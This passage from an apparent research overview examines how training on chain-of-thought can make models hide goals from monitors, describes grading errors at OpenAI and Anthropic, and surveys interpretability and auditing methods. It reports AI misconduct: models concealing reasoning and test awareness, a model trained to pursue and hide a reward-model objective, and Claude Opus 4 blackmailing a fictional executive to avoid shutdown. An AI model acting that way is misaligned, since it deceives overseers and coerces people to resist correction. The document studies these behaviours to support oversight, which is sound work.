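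Even in the bad scenario, monitors might still catch many harmful actions, because a model that had learned not to mention its goals would probably still reveal such actions in its reasoning while planning them. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's goals, and might train the next model on this one's outputs without knowing that the evidence was missing.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

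Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought. In some cases that code included preference models, which are trained to score how good an answer is. The error occurred only in tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and was later found in 7.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's episodes.

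Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to training, apparently because it hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority. A different technical error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Between those two models, Anthropic (2025) wrote in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

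Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers some effect plausible, either on the model's ability to reason without showing it or on its ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

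Neither result shows that the grading error was responsible. Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors, which could also make it better at keeping a secret. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 doesn't isolate the error's effect either, because the error affected both models.

Some evidence suggests that the damage was limited. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it apparently wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording, at least in mathematics. But a model that has learned to leave out an embarrassing motive can pass the same test. Redwood suspects that training on reasoning mostly produces this kind of omission. It changes what a model writes down when it doesn't have to, and does less to improve the model's ability to think without writing.

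### Finding the mistake in the record

Anyone who had looked for the 8% error would probably have found it. Reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would have given a person a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one chain of thought. The chance would have been under 1% for the error that affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples. Redwood thinks it should have taken a few hours' work to notice the larger error, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches such errors before training. It speculates that many teams were building RL environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

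A program can run the check on many saved rollouts by changing only the reasoning in each and scoring the rollout again. If a score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning.

The same method could test Redwood's worry about GPT-5.4 Thinking more directly than a comparison of average scores. Using only the affected grader and saved rollouts, a developer could insert an admission of a power-seeking goal into a few hundred rollouts and measure how much the grader lowers their scores. This would show whether the pressure existed, but not how much it had changed the model.

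### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

A model that has learned not to mention a power-seeking goal can produce the same transcripts as one that has no such goal. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently not applying optimisation to its models' reasoning, citing how openly o3 described its intentions to misbehave. This was a reasonable inference from the model's outputs, but they couldn't show which text the graders of later models had been given.

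The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes somewhat reassuring research that OpenAI published in March 2026. When asked to change their chains of thought or their final answers, models had much less control over their chains of thought. Among open-weight models, RL with automatically checkable rewards reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. Such limited control makes deliberate concealment harder. But a reward can make a kind of sentence rarer even if the model can't avoid it on request, just as ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often without anyone asking it to.

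A better comparison would start two training runs from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and settings, and show the grader the reasoning in only one. The developer would repeat both runs with several seeds and compare how often the resulting models admit to cheating, or mention goals they shouldn't have, in situations designed to bring these out. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the affected stage takes less compute but gives weaker evidence, because everything else in that stage also changes the model.

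OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant came close to this design, but the reported result is for the general monitorability score. Measuring how often a model makes a rare admission takes many more samples. If one model mentions a goal in 0.1% of rollouts and the other in 0.01%, 1,000 rollouts from each would contain about one mention in total. With 10,000 from each, the expected counts are 10 and 1, enough to suggest a difference.

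### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In September 2026 OpenAI stated a preventive rule that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during RL. Monitors may still read it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all its frontier RL runs, partly with reviewer models that examine reasoning and tool use. When the system finds a possible problem, it alerts a person. In September it flagged, within 15 minutes, a model that had reached the live internet during training.

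The rule depends on keeping the monitor's findings out of the reward. If a developer lowered the score of every rollout that the monitor flagged, the monitor would become a grader. Developers can also apply some of the same pressure indirectly, by changing the training process in response to what the monitor finds. Anthropic sometimes makes such changes, though it doesn't train directly against its monitors. If developers kept adjusting the training until the alerts stopped, they could end up with a model whose misbehaviour the monitors miss. Anthropic tries to avoid this by looking for the underlying cause, testing fixes on a separate evaluation, and never using its main monitoring and audits to tune those fixes.

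Rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A model that learns to sound careful and agreeable in its answers may start to reason in the same tone, an effect researchers have observed in RL. The two kinds of text can also mix. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes something like its private reasoning in messages to users, where graders can legitimately score it. Penalizing long reasoning can also make it less useful to monitors, because the model may save tokens by leaving out remarks they need.

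Habits can also pass from older models to newer ones, as ChatGPT's goblin habit did. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's reasoning training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The earliest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also filtered some of the transcripts with a tool that could read the chain of thought. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes on older models' outputs too, so preventing graders from seeing a new model's reasoning doesn't remove habits it copied from an older model.

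Redwood's reviewer thinks it very plausible that spillover and copied habits matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on the accidental grading. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar guess about Anthropic. He believes its models write out much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, mainly because the boundary between reasoning and graded answers is blurred. To test this, Anthropic would have to train a model that keeps the two separate and see whether it writes out more of its thinking.

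## What interpretability gains from a model's training history

If training has made a model's written reasoning less candid, researchers can still search its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, for signs that it recognises a test or is planning to deceive. But training shaped this evidence too, and a structure that looks important in a finished network may be left over from an early stage of training or may have been there before training began.

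### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues against explaining a network from its final state alone, much as people explained animals before Darwin. A structure in a network may have lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect of training that never had a function, just as much of our DNA seems to have none. There is some reason to expect leftovers in language models, because they change so much during training. Early on they behave like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they learn grammar later.

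Researchers usually check whether a structure matters by intervening, for example by switching off a neuron and seeing what changes. Saphra doesn't think this settles the question. She told Quanta Magazine that a model might become bad at French when a researcher switches off a particular neuron, but that the neuron may interact with so much of the network that the damage has little to do with what the researcher thinks the neuron does. An intervention can also put the network into a state it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically.

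Saphra nearly made a snapshot error herself when her team fine-tuned text classifiers with many different seeds. The results fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. Runs in the worse cluster could have been stuck there, which was the obvious explanation, or they could have been slow and would have reached the better solution with more training. The team could tell which only by looking at earlier checkpoints. These showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better one. Saphra therefore advises researchers to repeat any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints.

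### Neurons that respond to one class

Many image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. It is natural to assume that the network uses such a neuron to recognise cats. Researchers measure this selectivity with an index:

selectivity = (average response to the favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

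Earlier studies had switched off selective neurons in finished networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, explain why this test can mislead. If several neurons do the same job, removing one has little effect even if the job is essential. The rest of the network also learned to work with that neuron in place, so removing it doesn't show whether the network needed to develop it. They instead trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity added to the loss. In ResNet18, a small classifier, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero reduced accuracy by about 2%.

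*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) investigated why networks develop these neurons by following ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training made the network clearly less accurate, but applying the same penalty from the end of the first epoch or later left it almost as accurate as a normal network.

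This is good evidence for Saphra's view, since the neurons seem to have been useful at first and then persisted after they no longer were. But the result has limits. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks improve when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. That was true of Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18, but strong suppression from the start made ResNet-50 worse. The size of the penalty probably explains part of the difference, because the weakest one that Ranadive and colleagues tried had little effect no matter when it began. The neurons in the last group of layers also remained useful. They stayed selective, and throughout training, removing them did more damage than removing random neurons.

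The checkpoints and the extra training runs showed when the neurons mattered, but explaining why would require a theory. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is nearly linear early in training, so its later layers can rely on crude class signals from the earlier ones. They don't know how this helps the rest of training.

### Features in untrained networks

For language models, researchers more often study features than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a short list of features. If a layer outputs 768 numbers, the autoencoder might have 49,152 possible features and use only 32 of them for any one token. Another language model then takes the texts that activate a feature most strongly and generates an explanation, such as "names of rivers". To score the explanation, a model uses it to predict whether marked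 words in other texts activate the feature.

A sensible check is to repeat this on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on models from the open Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their step 0 checkpoints, saved before any learning, and with copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the explanations scored about as well for the untrained networks as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

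A network with random weights can produce readable features because its input is already text. The same token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list but preserve enough information to identify the token. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" in an untrained network. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, the features' interpretability scores dropped to near chance.

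Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and untrained networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has a spread of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as you would expect if later layers deal with more abstract matters, while features in untrained models remained tied to one or a few tokens. So a high score doesn't show that a feature came from training, but comparing the model with its step-0 checkpoint can help identify the features that did.

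Paulo and Belrose (2025) report a separate problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 possible features, only 30% appeared under different seeds. The language model was identical each time, so its training history can't explain the difference. Older kinds of autoencoder were more consistent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of the features it really uses. For safety work, failing to find a deception feature in one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

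### What the finished model can answer

Saphra accepts that some questions can be answered without a model's training history. To find out whether a model's activity contains information about the language of a text, a researcher needs only the finished model. Saphra also accepts that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training.

Interventions on a finished model have already been useful for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, a suspiciously good result, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. The team found that the original score was misleading without needing to know why training had produced the direction.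 Saphra's objection to interventions applies here, because subtracting any large vector might disrupt a model's behaviour. The natural control is to check whether subtracting random vectors of the same size has the same effect.

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used the case to argue for a change of direction in a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to the post, his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress with tasks that give clear feedback. The post also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, simple classifiers trained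 on a model's activations, and described them as boring but effective.

Part of the reason was that Nanda's team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' scores on measures such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity. It expected probes that used autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

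In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the larger aim of fully explaining how a model works. He argues that this would make it easier to choose between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. He compares fixing a model without that understanding to repairing software by changing settings until the fault goes away.

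Gao's evidence is that explanations are getting simpler. A well-known analysis from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, to explain one small grammatical skill. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. His team can explain skills of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to read. One commenter also doubted that anyone could understand a whole model, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind.

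*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, credits the pragmatic approach with keeping research tied to actual behaviour and addressing specific problems more directly. That seems right for a model already in use. Biderman and colleagues accept that such a model often needs short-term safeguards, but they blame recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, on the habit of leaving problems until after training. A vector that suppresses test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 won't work on its successor, and the finished weights don't explain why training made the model better at spotting tests. The training history becomes relevant if a developer wants to stop the next model from learning to spot them too.

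### Induction heads

The best-known discovery from following checkpoints concerns a simple kind of copying. If a text mentions "Carroll Street" and later says "Carroll" again, a good guess for the next word is "Street". Language models make this guess with a pair of attention heads. A head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Street" is marked with "Carroll". When "Carroll" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, searches for a token with that mark and copies it.

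In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form abruptly early in training. At the same time, models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Models with only one layer showed neither change, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. When the team altered the design so that one layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models improved abruptly too. In small models, switching off the heads removed most of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

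Timing of this kind is useful evidence, because a structure that causes an ability should appear no later than the ability. Researchers can strengthen the case by changing the timing. Biderman and colleagues describe work on a model that learned to fill in missing words. The model suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and soon afterwards got much better at difficult grammar. Researchers manipulated when the representation appeared and confirmed that it prompted the improvement.

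In later work, Biderman and colleagues cite findings that the ability to learn from context can be confined to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it. Induction heads may therefore become partial leftovers from earlier training themselves, at least for some tasks.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, another type of language model. The discovery has therefore been useful in practice, but for building better models rather than finding unsafe ones.

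### A network that learned to add

In one of the clearest studies of a training history, published in 2023, Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. After about 1,400 epochs, the network had memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but it still failed on the rest. Thousands of epochs later it quite suddenly began to get new pairs right, an effect known as grokking.

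The researchers first worked out how the finished network added. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds the angles. With 113 positions, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. The sum is 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. The network uses several circles at once, each with the numbers spaced differently.

They then measured how much each checkpoint depended on the circles by removing either the circles or everything else from the calculation. The method of adding developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, while the score on new pairs hardly moved. The score rose only when the penalty on large weights had cleared away the memorised answers.

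The internal measure would have given a developer long warning of the change, whereas the test score alone would have given none. This approach is attractive for safety, but Nanda's team could build their measure only because they had already analyzed a finished network with the ability. If nobody has yet seen a model with a particular dangerous skill, there is no finished example to study. Developers might learn what to measure from a smaller model or an earlier generation, if the skill works the same way there.

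### Following features through pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features in a language model without choosing them in advance. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several networks at once. They ran the same text through 32 of the 154 saved checkpoints of a Pythia model. For each token, the crosscoder produces one list of active features for all the checkpoints, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder.

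The size of a feature in each decoder shows how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. For a feature that detects plural nouns, sizes of 0.02, 0.3 and 1.0 at successive checkpoints would mean it was almost absent, then weak, then fully formed. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each feature in each checkpoint's activations. The classifiers made fewer errors where the decoder size was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between size and error.

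Some features were present in the random network before training and slowly faded, as Heap and colleagues also found. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the 143,000 steps. Before then, the model had mainly learned how common each word is and which words follow which. Features that registered the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense because induction depends on knowing the previous token.

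More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The complexity scores came from another language model's ratings of 100 features.

The team also examined how the model completes sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where it has to ignore the singular "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three features were each the most important at different times in training, so a single snapshot would have shown whichever one was most important at that time. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the skill, and keeping only those features preserved it.

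Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes in which the overall mechanisms stayed the same while the neurons involved kept changing. Such changes matter for any monitor that depends on a model's internals. For example, a developer who builds a probe for deception and then continues training the model should check that the probe still works.

A crosscoder trained with a different random seed might divide the activity into different features, which is the weakness Paulo and Belrose identified. Crosscoders also need saved checkpoints, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints used. Ge and colleagues studied only Pythia models and simple skills. Few outsiders could repeat the work on a commercial model, because companies rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training.

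### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

Developers always have the loss curve, but it averages over many skills. Suppose a model learns 50 skills at different times, and each one suddenly lowers the loss by 1 on the 2% of tokens it affects. The average loss then falls in 50 steps of 0.02, which look like a smooth slope on an ordinary plot.

In a 2026 study that Biderman and colleagues cite, Kangaslahti and colleagues found such breakthroughs in real training by splitting the loss by type of example. Developers could do something similar with saved checkpoints and no theory, provided they sort the examples in a useful way. A breakthrough in writing malicious code could easily disappear in a loss curve for code in general, but it would stand out if the developer kept a separate curve for malicious code.

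### The local learning coefficient

With the right metric, researchers could tell when a network's solution was changing without knowing what to look for. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how complex a solution is. It comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues based part of their argument about alignment on the same theory.

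Suppose two models each have one parameter, *w*, and their losses are *w*² and *w*⁴. Both have zero loss at *w* = 0. To keep the loss under 0.0001, *w* must be within 0.01 of zero in the first model but only within 0.1 in the second. The second model's minimum is flatter, so a rougher description of its parameter is good enough, and in this sense the theory counts it as simpler.

The LLC measures how quickly the acceptable range shrinks when the limit on the loss gets stricter:

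LLC = −log₂(volume where the added loss is under ε/2 ÷ volume where it is under ε), as ε approaches zero

Here ε is the limit, and the volume is the amount of parameter space around the minimum that stays within that limit. With one parameter, the volume is the length of the range. Halving the limit to 0.00005 shrinks the range for *w*² from 0.01 to 0.00707, a factor of 0.707, so the LLC is 0.5. The range for *w*⁴ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0841, a factor of 0.841, so the LLC is 0.25.

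The model with two weights from earlier had zero loss whenever *w*1 + *w*2 = 1. Its LLC is 0.5, the same as for a single parameter, because moving along that line doesn't change the loss. With a loss such as *w*1² + *w*2², which is zero only when both weights are zero, the LLC would be 1. So the LLC works like a count of the parameters that a solution really uses, though it need not be a whole number.

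Watanabe showed that an ideal statistical learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly:

*n* × loss + LLC × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose a detailed solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but an LLC that is 5 higher. With 1,000 examples, the better fit saves 10 and the complexity costs 5 × 6.9 = 34.5, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 examples, it saves 100 and costs 46, and the detailed solution wins. This gives a precise form to the claim that learning favours simple solutions until there is enough data to justify a complicated one. Gradient descent isn't an ideal learner, so the formula is only a rough guide to what it will do.

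### Measuring the coefficient in a language model

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the LLC by disturbing the parameters and watching the loss:

estimated LLC = *n*β × (average loss near the checkpoint − loss at the checkpoint)

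The number β controls how strongly the loss holds the parameters in place. In practice, a program starts at the checkpoint, takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, and averages the loss over those steps. A further term pulls the parameters back if they move too far from the checkpoint. For the two one-parameter models, with *n*β = 100 and no pull, the average losses would be 0.005 and 0.0025. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.5 and 0.25 again.

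Wang and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each attention head in a small, two-layer language model by varying only that head's weights and keeping the others fixed. The heads had similar LLCs early in training, then diverged. When a program grouped the heads by how their LLCs changed over training, the groups matched what the heads did. In the second layer, induction heads and heads that matched brackets had low LLCs, which fits the simple rules they follow. Heads that had memorised many common phrases had high LLCs.

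The team also measured the same heads on computer code. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code, which suggested that it had specialised. A separate test supported this. When the researchers switched that head off, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Its justification assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't. Nobody knows the true LLC of most networks, so nobody can check the estimates. Wang and colleagues think the order of the values is probably right even if the values themselves are not.

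The method is also hard to scale. The model in that study had only 16 heads and lacked the feed-forward layers that hold many of a normal model's parameters. Measuring 16 heads at 100 checkpoints takes 1,600 sampling runs. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 9,216 heads, so the same survey would take more than 900,000 runs on a far larger network. A developer could measure whole layers instead, but would lose much of the detail that made the method informative. A rise in the LLC also shows only that part of a network has become more complex, which doesn't mean it has learned something harmful.

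### Safety problems in production models

These studies explain how networks come to recognise images, add numbers and copy words. None of them looked for misbehaviour in a production model, and most of the researchers were instead trying to develop methods or test ideas about learning. Someone deciding whether to release a model can't yet use a crosscoder or an LLC to find out whether it is safe.

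The closest case is a comparison, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between a checkpoint from early in post-training and the final one. Features related to fake or suspicious situations were among those that had grown most in alignment tests. This helped explain why the test scores had improved, and it gave the interpretability team candidate features to suppress. The comparison required two checkpoints and a sparse autoencoder, but no theory of training. However, the problem wasn't discovered through the comparison alone, because the model had already written in some transcripts that it thought it was being tested.

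So far, checkpoints have been at least as useful to researchers who only test models' behaviour as to those who study their internals. Højmark and colleagues, for example, compared checkpoints of o3 and found that reward-seeking rose during training.

To show that internal measures can reveal more than behavioural tests, researchers would need to use them to detect a problem at a checkpoint where those tests still miss it. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus run would be a good test case, because the company knows how it turned out and ordinary evaluations largely missed the problem. Researchers could check whether any internal measure distinguishes its checkpoints from those of a normal run before the attacks on other systems begin. They would then need to try the same measure on a run whose outcome they didn't know.

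## Tracing a behaviour to its source in training

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model changed. A developer who wants to keep a behaviour out of the next model also has to find out what caused it, which could be a batch of documents, a reward, or a gap in the training data. Data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. The simplest method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but the largest Olmo 3 model took weeks to pretrain, so nobody could repeat that for each of its documents.

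### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Statisticians worked out the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The formula is:

change in behaviour ≈ (1/*n*) × (gradient of the behaviour)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The behaviour can be any number computed from the model, such as the log-probability it gives to a threatening reply. H is the Hessian of the average loss, a table of how much the gradient for each parameter changes when any parameter changes.

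The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss measures how hard the example pulls on each parameter at the end of training. At that point the pulls of all the examples balance, so removing one lets the parameters move. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull into how far they move. A parameter moves only a little if changing it makes the training loss rise steeply. The gradient of the behaviour then converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

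Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and outputs *w* for every input. The correct answers in its five training examples are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 12. With squared error, training brings *w* to the average, 6. For the example with the answer 12, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12, and the Hessian is 2. The formula predicts that removing this example would change *w* by −12/(2 × 5) = −1.2, to 4.8. Retraining without it gives 4.5. The formula underestimates the change because it assumes the removal is a very small change, and here it takes away a fifth of the data. With a thousand examples, the error would be negligible.

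Large networks cause worse problems. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it. It may also have no inverse. In the two-weight model from earlier, the loss has no curvature along the line where it is zero, so the formula would have to divide by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small number to the diagonal of the Hessian, which acts like a weak spring holding each parameter in place. The result then depends partly on the number the researcher chose. Finally, researchers have to compute a gradient for every training example that might matter, and doing this for a whole pretraining set takes about as much computation as training did.

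In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian layer by layer and searching only part of the pretraining text. One of their test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant said it would rather not be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential texts were mainly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person. But they couldn't check this estimate by pretraining the model again without those stories.

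### What retraining would do, and what one run owes to an example

The effect of an example can depend on when it appears in training. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the correct answer for one example. There are three examples, with the answers 8, 0 and 0. If the 8 comes first, *w* goes to 4, then 2, then 1. If the 8 comes second, *w* ends at 2, and if it comes last, *w* ends at 4. Without the 8, *w* stays at 0.

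Someone investigating a run in which the 8 came first should conclude that that example contributed 1 to the finished model. To find the example's effect when the data are shuffled and the model is retrained, they should average over the three orders, which gives about 2.3. Biderman and colleagues complain that research on data attribution often confuses these two questions.

An investigator trying to explain what a released model did needs to know about the run that produced it, while a developer deciding whether to leave some text out of the next model's data needs to know what would happen in retraining, with a new seed and a new data order. The influence function doesn't quite answer either question. It uses only the finished parameters, so it can't account for the order in which the model saw its training examples, and Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks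 it often predicts the results of retraining poorly. They found that it comes closer to predicting what would happen if training continued from the finished model with slightly less weight on a given example and a penalty that kept the model's outputs from changing much.

In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC, a much more accurate method for estimating how each training example affected a model's behaviour in a particular training run. It treats the whole run as one long calculation that starts from a weight on each example and ends with the model's behaviour. It then works backwards through every update to find how the behaviour would change if each weight changed slightly. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed small random groups of examples, repeated the training with everything else fixed, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The rank correlation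 was close to 1 for an image classifier and for fine-tuned language models, while the predictions of earlier methods were often only weakly correlated with the actual changes.

This accuracy requires an unusually complete training record. The program has to reproduce the run exactly, including the order of the data and the random choices, and go back through it for each behaviour it explains. The language models in the tests had at most about 2 billion parameters. The predictions also get worse as the removed group gets larger, which matters if the suspected cause is a whole genre of text. When thousands of stories have roughly the same effect on a model, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. An investigator would want to know what happens when all of them are removed, and a training experiment is often more convincing evidence of that than an attribution score.

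### A hidden objective for auditors to find

Data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An auditor may not know what to look for, and in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed the auditing game mentioned earlier around that problem. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. (Reward model is another name for a preference model.) The training had three parts:

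1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to one, they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, however unsuitable.
2. The model was rewarded for acting on most of these biases. It then began to act on the remaining ones too, although it had only read about them.
3. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that something was. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth failed, as it could only talk to the model through an interface. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour, and searches of the training data, where they found the invented documents that accounted for the odd behaviour.

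The winning teams didn't need a theory of how training produces objectives, because the record described the model's objective in plain English. Real audits are likely to be harder. In an ordinary RL run, an objective such as pleasing the grader would develop from thousands of scored rollouts, and none of them would have to mention it. An auditor would have to infer the objective from which rollouts scored well, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

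Marks and colleagues also found a way to uncover the model's hidden objective without the training data. The model had learned not to reveal the objective in the assistant's turns, but it could reveal it when they had it write the user's turns. The fourth team might have had a better chance with an interface that allowed this.

Later experiments replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and that combining many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, provides 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, so that researchers can compare auditing tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, which supports the suspicion that the original game was easier than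 most real cases. The agents benefited less from tools for inspecting a model's internals than from tools that used other models to write many varied prompts. Tools that worked well on their own often didn't help an agent that had to choose when to use them and interpret the results.

### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional executive

Anthropic planted the objective in that experiment, so it knew the answer. When Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests in 2025, Anthropic had to investigate without knowing the cause in advance. Palat describes the tests in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Given access to the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, the model read that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in up to 96% of trials.

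Palat reports that the company first suspected post-training had encouraged this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as coding. Or post-training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They now think this gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses, and the model may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

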